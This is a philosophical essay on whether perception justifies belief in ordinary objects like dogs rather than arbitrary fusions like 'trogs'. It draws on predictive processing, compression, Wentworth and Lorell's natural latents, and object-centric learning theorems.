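Mark Heller gave a short version of the argument in 1990. He held that we divide up the world in whatever way serves our purposes, so "there is little chance that the resulting ontology will be the true ontology" (quoted in Osborne). An ontology is an account of what exists. Heller discounted the possibility that we had hit on the true one by coincidence.

Osborne thinks that such remarks need evidence about how people actually come to see objects. He turns them into an argument with two premises:

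1. **Explanatory premise:** There is no appropriate explanatory connection between our common-sense beliefs about which kinds of objects exist and the facts about which kinds exist.
2. If there is no such connection, those beliefs are unjustified.

He supports the first premise by claiming that the best explanation of our beliefs is "off-track", meaning that the beliefs do not track the facts about which objects exist. A belief can be true and still be off-track. Osborne imagines a woman who doesn't know that a neurological condition makes everything look green to her. When she looks at grass, she correctly believes that it is green, but she would have believed the same of snow.

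Osborne's evidence comes mostly from research on vision. Infinitely many arrangements of things in space could produce any given image on the retina, so the visual system has to infer which one is present, and its capacity is limited. We group things that are close together, similar, familiar or useful in combination. A chair's legs, seat and back meet all these conditions, while a dog and a tree usually meet none. Osborne argues that things are no more likely to compose a further thing because they are familiar or useful in combination.

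One might reply that evolution would have favoured true beliefs about objects, since some objects are food and others are predators. Osborne answers that atoms arranged applewise would be just as nourishing even if they composed no object. Treating the atoms as a unit could also save mental effort even if there were no apple.

The argument is weaker for cues such as common motion. Osborne accepts that vision is fairly reliable about where things are and how they move. If things compose an object when they are fastened together, seeing them move together is good evidence that there is an object. So we can't tell whether the cue is irrelevant until we know when composition occurs, which is the question in dispute. Osborne replies that our vision would work the same way if universalism were true, so the cue doesn't favour common sense over universalism. That seems right, because we may perceive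 that the parts of a dog are fastened together, but not that things fastened in that way compose something.

Osborne asks what explains our beliefs, not what we would have believed if the facts had been different. This avoids a difficulty, because most answers to the special composition question are supposed to be necessarily true. Suppose someone claims that we would have believed in dogs even if their parts had composed nothing. If fastened things necessarily compose something, that situation is impossible, and it's unclear what we would have believed in it.

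The argument applies mainly to restrictivists who rely on common sense. Osborne says it doesn't apply, or at least not clearly, to universalists and nihilists who rely on other arguments, such as the argument from vagueness. Conventionalists can answer it easily, because they think our beliefs and practices help explain which objects there are.

### A guarantee from universalism

Universalists, who hold that any things at all compose an object, can explain why it's no coincidence that we are right about dogs. On their view, our ancestors would have picked out an object no matter which things they grouped together. But Korman calls the debunking argument a "double-edged sword" that also threatens permissive views, and in *Debunking Perceptual Beliefs about Ordinary Objects* he challenges the reply that an abundance of objects guarantees that our beliefs are accurate.

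The guarantee depends on how good the reasons for universalism are. The argument from vagueness leaves a choice between "always" and "never", and universalists choose "always" because they are confident that some composite objects exist. If that confidence comes from seeing dogs and tables, it rests on the kind of belief the debunker has called into question. Universalists therefore need another reason to reject nihilism before they can use their view to defend perception.

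The guarantee also doesn't cover everything we ordinarily believe about objects. It implies that something fills the dog's outline now, but not that this thing will survive a haircut and cease to exist when the dog dies. Guaranteeing that would require plenitude, the view that there is an object for every possible pattern of survival.

Fairchild and Hawthorne (2018), in *Against Conservatism in Metaphysics*, defend a permissive view but don't find this kind of argument against restrictivists promising. They object mainly that a world with trees but no trogs would be "weird", not that nobody could know about it. They also compare seeing an object to seeing a hole in a piece of cheese. Perhaps the cheese around the hole causes the experience and the hole does nothing, yet people still seem able to know that there is a hole. But nobody doubts that cheese with the right shape has a hole in it,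 whereas nihilists doubt that simples in the right arrangement compose a dog.

### Maria's photograph

Korman rejects trogs, but he has worked out the debunking argument against his own view in some detail. In the main example in *Conservatism, Counterexamples and Debunking* (Korman 2020), Maria sees an image of a red ball and believes that a red ball caused it. She then learns that the camera took a black-and-white photograph and that a computer program added the colour. Red and blue produce the same shade of grey, and the program coloured the ball red because the printer had more red ink. Maria should now stop believing that a red ball caused the image, although one may have.

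Our position may be similar. The light reaching us from a garden is compatible with a tree, with branches stuck to part of a trog, and with atoms arranged treewise that compose nothing. The debunker claims that we see a tree because seeing things that way helped our ancestors reproduce, and that this is no better a reason than the supply of ink.

Chris Tillman and Joshua Spencer replied that the cases differ, because someone with a different printer would have got a blue ball, whereas people all see trees. They added that Maria knows there are plenty of blue things for the program to get wrong. Korman therefore changes the example. The photograph now shows a distant planet, and every copy of the program turns both red and blue things red, because red ink was cheaper when and where the program was written. The copies always agree, and Maria has no particular reason to think that there are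 blue things on the planet. It still seems that she should suspend judgement.

Korman's own answer is that we have a capacity he calls apprehension, through which facts about how the world divides into objects influence how we perceive and think about it. If we have this capacity, it's no accident that we believe in trees and not trogs. But it's hard to see how apprehension could work. Osborne quotes Alvin Goldman's complaint that scientists know of no medium that could carry such information to the mind. Light can carry information about a tree's shape but not, as far as anyone knows, about whether the tree's atoms compose something.

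Korman now says he should have put more emphasis on how easy it is to resist every clear version of the debunking argument so far, though he suspects there may be a better one. Resisting those versions is probably a more promising defence than appealing to apprehension, because apprehension is mysterious enough to make a restrictivist's position look worse.

Ivanov and Schipper (2025), in *Perceptual metaphysics*, offer another defence. They argue that perception could give us evidence of composite objects if naïve realism is true. On this view, when someone sees a dog, the dog itself is part of her experience. So if all goes well, her experience presents her with the thing that makes her belief true. But a nihilist will say that this never happens, and someone who is unsure whether dogs exist can't settle the matter by checking whether a dog is part of her experience.

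### Dogs as common causes

The most detailed reply from the science of perception is due to Gładziejewski, in *Un-debunking ordinary objects with the help of predictive processing* (2021). According to predictive processing, a theory in neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects itself when the predictions fail. Gładziejewski's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Sensory signals are ambiguous, so the brain has to infer what causes them.
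2. When several features, such as a shape, a colour and a texture, keep changing together, the brain infers that they have a common cause.
3. It tests this by predicting what will happen next, including what will happen if the person moves around or pushes something.
4. Over time, its predictions will succeed only if its model of the causes resembles the real causes.
5. A model with dogs and trees predicts better than one with trogs.
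6. So perception represents dogs and trees because of how the world is.

The rule that the brain approximately follows is Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H in the light of evidence E:

> P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

To see how this favours dogs over trogs, suppose someone looks through a window for ten seconds at two patches of colour, one of which moves about half the time. The patches match in a given second if both move or both stay still. If they have separate causes, the chance of a match each second is 50%. Suppose that if they have a common cause, it is 99%. The dog's head and tail match in all ten seconds, which is (0.99/0.5)<sup>10</sup>, or about 930, times more likely if they have a common cause. The dog's head and the tree trunk match only in the five seconds when the dog stays still, which is about ten million times more likely if their causes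 are separate.

Gładziejewski also explains why we see a rabbit instead of a collection of arbitrary rabbit parts. A model with one cause is simpler than a model with many, and complicated models tend to fit accidental features of past signals, which makes them worse at predicting new ones.

This is a good answer to the charge that our ways of grouping things are arbitrary. As Gładziejewski points out, debunkers have not shown that the principles of grouping are off-track, and several of these principles match regularities in natural scenes. But he acknowledges that his argument is conditional. Predictive processing may turn out to be false, and some people who accept it deny that the brain contains a model of the world.

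### Icons and maps

Gładziejewski compares perception to a map, which helps a traveller only because its layout resembles the layout of the land. He contrasts this view with one from 2015, in which Donald Hoffman and his colleagues compare perception to a computer's desktop. Someone can delete a file by dragging a red icon to a picture of a bin, but nothing inside the computer is red or moves to a bin. On their view, perceiving cats and rocks might likewise help us act successfully even if nothing in the world corresponded to them.

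The two comparisons are more alike about grouping than they look. An icon is the wrong colour and shape for a file, but it would be useless if dragging it deleted half of one file and half of another. So even on the desktop, what we treat as a unit has to match something that behaves as a unit. However, a designer could have given us one icon for each folder, or for each paragraph, and we could have used those successfully too. The desktop therefore illustrates a worry that Gładziejewski raises about his own argument. There may be several ways of dividing up the world that let us predict it well, and our biology may limit us to one of them.

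### Whether the cause has to be a dog

Suppose that the dog's head and tail do have a common cause. A nihilist will say that the cause is some simples arranged dogwise, which together produce everything we see. This hypothesis makes the matching movements exactly as likely as the hypothesis that the simples also compose a dog. When two hypotheses make the evidence equally likely, Bayes's rule implies that the evidence leaves their relative odds unchanged:

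> P(dog | E) / P(simples only | E) = P(dog) / P(simples only)

So no amount of watching will give us a reason to prefer one to the other. Gładziejewski concedes in a footnote that if there were only atoms arranged chairwise, we would still have experiences as of chairs. He doesn't claim to answer the debunking argument about composition, and he thinks questions about causal structure are easier to study scientifically.

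Appealing to simplicity doesn't usually help a restrictivist break the tie, because someone who believes in the dog usually believes in its trillions of simples as well, so her theory has one more thing in it. A brain does better to keep a single record of where the dog is than a separate record for each simple, but a nihilist can interpret this record as a summary of where the simples are. Korman makes a similar point about physical systems. We can calculate the average height of some people without supposing that there is a further person with that height.

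We can't always infer an object from a common cause. The lamps along a street may come on together every evening because one sensor controls them. The sensor is their common cause, but it isn't an object made of lamps. Gładziejewski can reply that the lamps would fail a further test, because if we moved one, the others would stay where they were. This shows that what matters is how things respond when we interfere with them, and nihilists and universalists can agree about that.

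Other writers have used the same kind of theory to reach different conclusions about what exists. Schwaninger (2019), in *What Simulations Teach Us About Ordinary Objects*, explains our experience of objects by how the brain processes information, and argues that quantum physics leaves no room for objects as we usually conceive of them. In a later paper, *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, Gładziejewski (2025) holds that our everyday picture of the world represents a structure in sensory data, which is a more modest claim than that there are dogs and no trogs.

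### Two explanations of agreement

Gładziejewski also appeals to agreement. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that reality would drive investigators who began with opposed views to the same conclusion. Gładziejewski thinks something similar happens in perception, since sight and touch lead us to the same objects, and people in different cultures have much the same idea of a physical object.

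Agreement rules out chance, since learners that grouped things at random would almost never match. But in Maria's second case, every copy of her program agrees that the things on the planet are red, and this is no evidence of their colour, because the copies all come from one source. People may likewise agree about dogs because they share an origin. If a shared world and a shared origin would each make agreement almost certain, agreement is no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

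To separate them, we would have to vary the learners' surroundings and their designs independently:

| | If the shared world explains agreement | If shared origins explain agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Learners of one design, in worlds where different things move together | They come to single out different things | They go on singling out the same sorts of things |
| Learners of unrelated designs, in the same world | They come to single out the same things | They single out different things |

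For example, experimenters could raise chicks with a virtual dog and trunk that always moved together, despite a gap between them. If the chicks came to treat the pair as one object, their experience would explain it. If they still treated it as two, that would suggest an inherited habit. It would also help to know whether learners disagree at first and agree more as they gain experience, as Peirce's idea implies. Gładziejewski cites evidence that, unlike Maria's program, people can revise even assumptions psychologists once thought were fixed, such as that light comes from above.

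The two explanations can both be partly true. Natural selection may have worked like a slow kind of learning, as Gładziejewski suggests, and we may have inherited a habit of following connected things because such things really do stay together. The agreement of a billion people would then partly reflect how the world is, but it would count as roughly one piece of evidence, just as a billion people repeating one witness's story don't make it much more credible. Agreement among learners with separate histories would be stronger evidence. An artificial learner trained on outlines that people drew wouldn't have a separate history in this sense.

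### What agreement would leave open

Suppose these experiments favoured the shared world, and learners with nothing in common all came to single out dogs. This would be strong evidence against the claim that singling out dogs is only a human habit. As we saw, it would also be a problem for conventionalists.

Agreement among learners wouldn't tell us whether dogs exist. A restrictivist can say that the learners found the dogs because there are dogs and no trogs. But universalists and nihilists can accept the selection premise that learners single out whatever moves as a unit, so they would have predicted the same agreement.

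The result would favour restrictivism only if learners responded to facts about composition that they couldn't infer from how things were arranged and how they moved. In Korman's example, a sculptor creates a statue, while random collisions that knock a meteoroid into exactly the same shape create nothing. If learners who didn't know how either was formed reliably treated only the sculptor's work as a new object, that would be strong evidence that facts about objects guide perception. Restrictivists don't predict this, and most would be very surprised by it. They think we find objects by noticing ordinary features such as shape and motion, but those features would explain the agreement equally well if nothing ever composed anything.

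## Whether the world favours some divisions for any learner that predicts

Universalists and nihilists can agree that a learner does better to track dogs than trogs. If this is true of every learner that has to predict its surroundings, then very different learners should divide the world in much the same way, whichever view of composition is right. Arguing for this requires explaining what makes one division better than another and why a learner would end up with the better one.

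### Groupings that fit the world

Lewis believed that every fusion exists, but not that all fusions are equally good things to talk about. He held that a few properties are perfectly natural. Things that share one of them really resemble each other, and together these properties are just enough to describe everything completely without repetition. The usual candidates come from physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are more natural the more briefly we can define them in terms of the perfectly natural ones, so "negatively charged" is more natural than "grue".

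Lewis applied the same idea to objects. Most fusions have arbitrary edges, but a few have edges where the nature of things changes. A dog's skin is such an edge, because flesh differs from air in density and chemistry. The dog's left half has no such edge where it meets the right half. But the test doesn't exclude the trog, because its surface is the dog's surface together with the tree's, and nearly every point on it separates something solid from air. To exclude it, Lewis would have to add that the parts of a good object stick together.

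Sider's notion of structure has a similar gap. *Reference Magnetism*, an online discussion of his work, describes his example of a cow and two identical electrons, in which he would group the electrons together and leave out the cow. But the electrons would still belong in the same group if one of them were in another galaxy, and nobody would conclude that they made up one object. A learner that had discovered all the natural kinds would still have to work out which things to treat as a unit.

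A learner would also need a reason to care about natural kinds. If people who spoke of grue and bleen predicted the world as well as we do, they would have no reason to switch to "green" and "blue". Sider could answer that the laws of nature are shorter when stated in natural terms, so a learner looking for short laws will find those terms. But then brevity and prediction explain the learner's choice of terms, and we might as well start from them.

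### Patterns that save bits

As Gładziejewski explains, Daniel Dennett proposed in 1991 that a pattern is real if it allows a description of some data that is shorter than the data. His main example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off at each step depending on how many of their neighbours were on. Some configurations behave like moving things. A glider, for instance, is a group of five "on" cells that regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

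Suppose a grid of a million cells is empty except for one glider. Recording every cell for a thousand steps takes a billion bits, each the answer to a yes-or-no question. Someone who knows what gliders are can describe the same history with about 20 bits for the glider's starting cell and four more for its direction and the stage of its cycle. Whether this shorter description works is a matter of mathematics and doesn't depend on anyone's interest in gliders.

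The same reasoning favours dogs. Suppose someone records every second, for 1,000 seconds, whether a dog's head is moving and whether its tail is, and each moves about half the time, at random from one second to the next. Separate records take 2,000 bits. If the tail matches the head 99% of the time, she can record the head in 1,000 bits and list the tail's exceptions in about 81 more. She gains nothing by combining the dog's record with the tree trunk's. The trunk never moves, so its record takes almost no space, and if she described the trog as moving, she would still have to specify which part moved.

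We have to count the bits needed to correct a rule's mistakes as well as the bits needed to state it, because a short rule that makes many mistakes isn't a good description. Gładziejewski illustrates this with the string 0110111001101110. Repeating "01" eight times takes two bits to state but gets ten digits wrong, for a total of 12. Repeating "01101111" twice takes eight bits to state and gets two digits wrong, for a total of 10, which is better than copying out all 16. (He doesn't count the bits needed to say "repeat" or to locate the errors.) Repeating "01101110" twice, which he doesn't consider, takes eight bits and gets nothing wrong. So a learner that chooses the best description it has thought of can still miss a better one.

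Gładziejewski uses this to connect Dennett's idea with theories of the brain. In an efficient code, something with probability P takes about −log<sub>2</sub> P bits, so likely things get short descriptions. For a model M and data D,

> total length = L(M) + L(D | M) ≈ −log<sub>2</sub> P(M) − log<sub>2</sub> P(D | M).

By Bayes's rule, the model that minimizes this total is also the most probable given the data. So if the brain approximately follows Bayes's rule, it extracts patterns in Dennett's sense whenever it learns to predict its sensory input.

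He also reports Bird's 2023 answer to the special composition question. Roughly, some things compose an object when information about the whole efficiently compresses the relevant information about them, they aren't just a portion of a larger collection with the same pattern, and we can't split them without losing efficiency. This answer handles the garden better than the bound-state condition. The dog's left half doesn't count as an object because it is only a portion of the dog, and the trog doesn't count because we can split it without losing efficiency.

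Which collections count as objects depends a lot on which information is relevant, though. If we care about movement, the largest collection with the same pattern is the dog and its collar, so the dog alone seems not to qualify while it is wearing one. If we care about digestion, the collar is no longer included. If we care about blood groups, a pair of identical twins compresses very well, even when they live in different countries.

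Gładziejewski thinks that compression plausibly vindicates ordinary objects against both nihilism and universalism. But a nihilist can accept the calculations and say they show only how well some simples can be predicted from others. Compression is more useful as a premise about which divisions learners should select, since any learner with limited memory has a reason to save space. It doesn't select a single division, though, because, as Dennett allowed, there are usually several efficient ways to compress the same data. These differ in how much detail they lose, how well they predict and how much effort they take to use, and the choice between them depends partly on what the learner is trying to do.

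Learners with different senses also receive different data. Gładziejewski points out that a brain in a vat that received exactly our sensory signals would find exactly our patterns, even if there were no dogs around it. Likewise, a learner that smells the garden and one that looks at it may find patterns that don't match.

### Summaries that matter far away

In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth says that abstracting usually means summarising the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant "far away". A cat across the field from a dog needs to know roughly where the dog is and how fast it is running, but not the position of each hair. He claims that we can often divide the world into chunks that have short summaries of this kind. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, most human concepts also work this way, and many kinds of mind converge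 on approximately the same ones.

*Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* asks why a water bottle seems like a thing and its left half doesn't. One kind of answer it describes is based on how information spreads. Information survives many stages only if nearly every stage preserves it almost perfectly. In a gas, for example, collisions between molecules quickly destroy almost every detail of the starting arrangement, leaving a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. A learner some distance away would have little besides these quantities to use for prediction.

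Other answers might come from the way minds are built, or from the need to translate between them. Ideally, all of these answers would pick out the same concepts, but nobody has shown that they do. The most precise result so far is about translation.

### What both halves of a stone show

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to everything they observe but may explain it with different hidden variables, called latents. The two divide what they observe into the same parts. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

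- **Mediation:** once you know the latent, the parts are independent, so that learning about one tells you nothing more about another. If a die has an unknown bias, the bias mediates between the rolls.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out the latent from any one part. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across a photograph if every small patch of the bicycle shows it.

Their central theorem is that any variable meeting the second condition is a function of any variable meeting the first. The proof is short when there are two parts and the conditions hold exactly. Let R be a variable that we can recover from either part, and let M be a variable that makes the parts independent. For simplicity, suppose that each possible value of M has positive probability.

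1. Choose a value m of M and a value r of R, and let p be the probability that R = r when M = m.
2. We can work out R from the first part or from the second, and the two answers always agree. So the probability that both answers are r is p.
3. When M = m, the parts are independent, and so are the answers we get from them. So the probability that both answers are r is also p × p.
4. Therefore p = p<sup>2</sup>, which means that p is either 0 or 1.
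5. The probabilities of all the values of R add up to 1, so exactly one value has probability 1. Once we know M, we know R.

Suppose that Alice's latent is natural. Wentworth and Lorell require Bob's latent to account for every connection between the parts, so the parts are independent once his latent is known. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's, whatever else his contains. If Bob's latent is natural too, each is a function of the other, so they carry the same information.

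Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if she can recover it from each part alone. Bob could use the whole first part as his latent, because someone who already knows all of it can't learn more about it from the second. He could equally use the whole second part. The guarantee has to cover both choices, so Alice's latent must be a function of each part.

Suppose a stone is equally likely to be granite or limestone, and call its type of rock S. Each half of the stone has its own scratches, which are independent of the rock and of the scratches on the other half. S is a natural latent because either half reveals it and, once we know it, examining one half gives us no further information about the other. Suppose also that Bob has no separate concept of granite, and sorts stones by rock and left-hand scratches together. His variable still makes the halves independent, and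 it determines S, as the theorem requires. The left-hand scratches alone wouldn't make the halves independent, because both halves would still show the same unknown rock.

Real evidence is less tidy. Suppose the left half is weathered and looks like the wrong rock 10% of the time. Someone who sees only that half still has this much uncertainty about S:

> 0.9 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

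She started with one bit of uncertainty, so redundancy now holds only roughly. Wentworth and Lorell show that the guarantee then weakens gradually. When mediation is exact, the uncertainty left about Alice's latent once we know Bob's is at most the sum of the errors for the two halves. Here that is 0.47 bits, and Bob can reach this limit by using the left half's appearance as his latent. If both halves were misleading 10% of the time, the limit would be 0.94 bits, so the result would guarantee almost nothing.

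More evidence in each half greatly reduces the uncertainty. If each half had nine grains, and each grain independently looked wrong 10% of the time, either half would leave less than 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the rock. Wentworth and Lorell give a similar example in which someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Either batch almost always shows whether the other came up mostly heads, leaving about 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. Solid objects suit the theorem because either half of a real stone has far more grains than anyone needs to identify the rock.

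### From shared variables to dogs

If the states of the dog and the tree are independent, they share no informative natural latent. They are still independent given a constant, such as the number 7, so by the theorem anything we can recover from both of them is a function of that constant and never varies. The dog's head and tail, by contrast, share a lot of information, including roughly where the dog is and how fast it is going. This looks like a reason, independent of human interests, to prefer dogs to trogs.

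But the dog and the tree both get wet when it rains. If we can tell from either one whether it has rained, and nothing else connects them, then the rain is a natural latent for the pair. It doesn't follow that they are one object, just as it didn't for the street lamps with a common cause. Half of one stone and half of another from the same quarry may also share everything that the two halves of one stone share. The theorem is about variables, and a variable can connect parts without marking the boundary of an object. One could also require that the parts share more with each other than with anything else, but that requirement isn't part of the theorem.

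The theorem also assumes that someone has already chosen the parts. Suppose a learner keeps one record for the left half of the stone, with its rock and its scratches, and another for the right half. To avoid writing down the rock twice, she puts only scratches in the second record. Her records contain exactly the same information as Alice's, so she can make the same predictions. But her two records are independent, so they have no informative natural latent. S has disappeared because she divided the information differently to save space, which is the aim of compression.

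Wentworth and Lorell say that they assume the learners agree on how to divide the world into parts, and that they usually picture parts separated in space or time. For two learners with eyes, regions of space are a fairly obvious choice. It is less clear what a learner that perceives by smell would choose. Because the theorem assumes agreement about parts, it can't show that learners will reach that agreement.

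The assumption of equal predictions has some independent support. In 2025, Richens and colleagues showed that an agent that does well enough at every goal in a sufficiently varied family of multi-step tasks must contain a good estimate of how its actions change its surroundings (described in Nayebi 2026, *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*). So two such agents in the same surroundings should predict similar things. But the result applies to agents that observe their surroundings completely and always respond to the same situation in the same way. It also leaves out narrow learners, such as the alarm that only had to detect a dog near a tree.

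Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. Bob's variable determines the type of rock, but he may never have thought of granite as something to keep track of. Wentworth and Lorell add an informal argument for convergence. A natural latent is the least a learner has to remember about one part to predict another, so learners with limited capacity should tend to use it. It is also the most a learner can recover from any single part, so it should be useful to learners that sometimes lose part of their input. Both reasons are plausible, but Wentworth and Lorell say that explaining convergence wasn't the paper's main aim.

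### Scale and the observer

Some critics argue that summaries of this kind depend on the observer's scale and choices. They start with the other side's favourite example, the gas. Physicists often define the entropy of a gas by grouping its possible detailed states into cells and counting them, and the motion of the molecules doesn't fix the size of the cells. If we follow the exact probability of every detailed state instead, the entropy never grows. Temperature, too, corresponds to the average energy of moving molecules in a thin gas but to something else in a box of light.

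The critics add that theories for different scales don't always fit together smoothly. We can usually treat light as rays, but in the bright curve that a lamp makes inside a cup, the ray theory predicts infinite brightness. The wave theory avoids this, but physicists need special approximations to identify the curve in it. If physics is a patchwork like this, more data may never lead every learner to the same concepts. Learners also always get their data by interacting with the world at a particular scale. Cameras record roughly the light that people can see, and people decide where to point them. Systems that learn from photographs may therefore agree because they share a human point of view.

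The point about cells is weaker than it seems. For a fixed number of molecules, making all the cells smaller by the same factor adds a constant to the entropy and leaves the temperature unchanged. A natural latent is also defined by what distant chunks of the gas have in common, not by cells, and many ways of choosing chunks will give the same temperature. Temperature has a different physical basis in light, but that isn't a problem because the theorem applies to each system separately.

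Dependence on scale is harder to avoid. A single molecule reveals very little about the temperature, so temperature is a natural latent only for chunks with many molecules. Timescale matters too. Wentworth and Lorell discuss systems in which some features last over a given period while the rest get scrambled, so that the lasting features are approximately a natural latent between the start and the end. When the sculptor is away for an afternoon, both the shape and the weight of her clay last. If she remodels the clay every day, only the weight lasts from one week to the next. A learner therefore has a reason to follow statues if it looks every hour, but clay if it looks every week.

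The summaries still aren't arbitrary, because any learner that looked only once a week would find that the shape had changed and the weight hadn't, whatever its goals. The critics have shown that two learners can make different divisions because they observe at different scales, without either being mistaken.

A lasting summary also differs from a lasting object. Gładziejewski argues that if we pause the Game of Life and swap two "on" cells between two gliders, nothing in the grid determines which glider is which afterwards. A reply to *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* says we would still like an account of what it is for an object to persist, and suggests comparing the predictions we make about it at different places and times. This suggestion is only a sketch so far, and persistence is what the two learners at the sculptor's table disagreed about.

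### Sharks, dolphins and apples

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, more modestly suggests that learners come to share abstractions when they face similar pressures in similar surroundings. It compares them to sharks and dolphins, which had very different ancestors but have similar shapes because both need to move quickly through water. But the resemblance also depends on both animals having a backbone, since squid hunt in the same sea without one and look very different.

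The post predicts that very different learners will share some abstractions, because computation always takes resources and short descriptions require less of it. An apple described atom by atom has about 10<sup>25</sup> degrees of freedom, but a few numbers for its position and motion are often enough. Visitors from another planet should therefore have concepts of arithmetic and approximate objects. If they were about our size, they should also have concepts of containers and obstacles, and if they studied human records, they should learn the concepts of chairs and money. This prediction is useful because it implies which shared concepts should disappear first as learners become less like us.

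As evidence that design matters, the post cites work by Fort and colleagues on programs that classify images. An ordinary classifier can identify an apple correctly, yet label it a toaster after a change that people see as faint noise. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once, and the changes needed to fool them began to make sense to people. For example, the change that turned an elephant into a dinosaur made it green and added spikes. However, *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) reports that differences in design and training data don't explain which features recur across 162 models. Mistaking an apple for a toaster is also an error about what kind of thing it is, and a program could make that error while outlining the apple perfectly.

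Defenders of natural abstractions doubt that the two hypotheses differ. In a reply to the post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, one says that the repeated evolution of wings and the physical laws that make flight possible are aspects of the same phenomenon. Another argues that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use few resources, are close to universal. The dispute is largely about how much learners must share before they agree. Those pressures are a reasonable answer for gliders and dogs, but if learners also need eyes, bodies about a metre long, or a library of human photographs, the post's more cautious description is better.

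In another exchange under the post, a critic objects that natural abstractions need a privileged measure of similarity, since colours that are close together in one coordinate system may be far apart in another. A defender answers that information doesn't depend on coordinates. He draws dots from two sources and warps the picture until no clusters are visible, yet we can still work out fairly well which source each dot came from. For natural latents, he is right as long as we recode each part separately. Alice could describe both halves of the stone in a private code, and S would still be a natural latent. But his answer fails if the recoding moves information from one part to another, as the thrifty learner's did, so we still need a privileged division into parts.

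People may be a counterexample. A comment on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that languages, cultures and academic fields use different abstractions, although human brains are nearly identical. Wentworth and Lorell instead emphasise that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have largely narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear it. Both facts fit the results on children, who agreed about whisks across languages but disagreed about lumps of wax. But babies have similar brains as well as similar surroundings, so their quick learning doesn't show that the world alone narrowed down the meanings. Wentworth and Lorell also cite the Platonic representation hypothesis, that large neural networks converge on common representations, which Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, calls influential but somewhat controversial.

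The hope in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, is that a capable system will already have concepts that match ours, so that people need only find them and point to them. One speaker in *Dialogue*, an online exchange about whether goodness is a natural abstraction, claims that leading language models have come to grasp what it is to be good, rather than merely mirroring human values. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* warns that a system's idea of goodness might match ours in ordinary cases but differ when the system pursues it hard, as the classifier's idea of an apple did, so handing over important decisions would be risky. Those who stress scale and human data expect current systems to remain fairly easy to understand only as long as developers keep training them on what people write and photograph. One of the post's critics expects many abstractions to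 be shared but guesses that goodness isn't one of them.

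## What artificial learners pick out

Engineers choose how an artificial learner works and what it learns from. This lets them test whether different learners pick out the same objects, using experiments that nobody could run on children. For some simple learners, they can prove in advance which objects the learner will pick out.

### Two objects in six patches

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, proved a theorem of this kind for programs that learn from unlabelled pictures. They assume that each picture comes from a generator, a procedure that turns hidden numbers into pixels. The numbers are grouped into slots, one for each object. One slot might hold a dog's position, size and colour. The learner receives only the pictures and has to form its own slots.

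In the photograph of the dog and the tree, the dog is in patches 1 to 3 and the tree is in patches 4 to 6. In a simple generator, a number d sets the dog's brightness and a number t sets the tree's, so the six patches have brightness d, d, d, t, t, t. The theorem makes two assumptions about the generator, compositionality and irreducibility.

Compositionality means that each pixel depends on at most one slot. That is true here, because no patch depends on both d and t.

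Irreducibility means that an object's pixels never fall into two independent groups. To check this, we count how many separate numbers it takes to describe every small change that the slot can produce in a group of pixels. (This count is the rank of a matrix of derivatives.) Two groups, A and B, are independent if

> rank(A and B together) = rank(A) + rank(B).

Patch 1 has rank 1, patches 2 and 3 together have rank 1, and all three together still have rank 1, since d controls them all. So these two groups are not independent, and neither are any others we could make by dividing the dog's patches. A slot for the trog would have to hold both d and t. The dog's patches have rank 1, the tree's have rank 1, and all six together have rank 2, so the trog can be split into two independent groups.

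According to the theorem, the learner's slots must match the generator's if the learner can reconstruct every picture from its own numbers, those numbers vary smoothly with the picture, and no pixel in the reconstruction depends on more than one of the learner's slots. Matching means that each of the learner's slots carries all the information in one of the generator's slots and none from the others. The learner may still order the slots differently or record brightness on a different scale.

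The example shows roughly why this works. Suppose the learner has two slots that hold one number each. If it stored u = d + t in one and v = d − t in the other, it could still reconstruct the picture, since d = (u + v)/2 and t = (u − v)/2, but patch 1 would depend on both slots. It can't make a slot for the trog either, because that slot would have to hold two numbers. So it has to give the dog one slot and the tree the other.

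If each slot had room for two numbers, the learner could store d and t together and leave the other slot unused. The theorem therefore assumes that the learner has exactly as much room as the generator uses, but most successful programs have more. Brady and colleagues tested three of them on pictures of two to four simple shapes, with slots of 16 numbers for shapes with only five properties. The slots picked up some information about other shapes, but they generally matched the true shapes better when the program reconstructed the pictures well and kept each pixel to one slot.

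An object can fail to be irreducible even if the same number affects all of its parts. Suppose patch 3 shows the tail, and its brightness is d + e, where e is a further number in the dog's slot. The rest of the dog has rank 1, the tail has rank 1, and together they have rank 2, so the tail counts as independent even though d affects it. This happens because we can't work out d from the tail alone. If the tail covered two patches, with brightness d + e and d − e, we could work out d from either the tail or the rest of the dog, and the whole dog would be irreducible. Being able to work out d from either part is close to the redundancy condition for natural latents.

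But the two approaches treat co-occurrence differently. A coffee cup makes it more likely that a table is nearby, but Brady and colleagues don't want to count the cup and the table as one object. They define independence by how the generator makes the pixels, not by how often things occur together. So if rain usually wets the dog and the tree at the same time, that doesn't make them one object, as long as the generator could also produce a wet dog beside a dry tree.

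### The objects in the generator

The theorem defines success as matching the generator's slots, so someone has to choose the slots. If a programmer let one number control the brightness of both the dog and the tree, the trog would satisfy both assumptions, and the theorem would guarantee that the learner found it.

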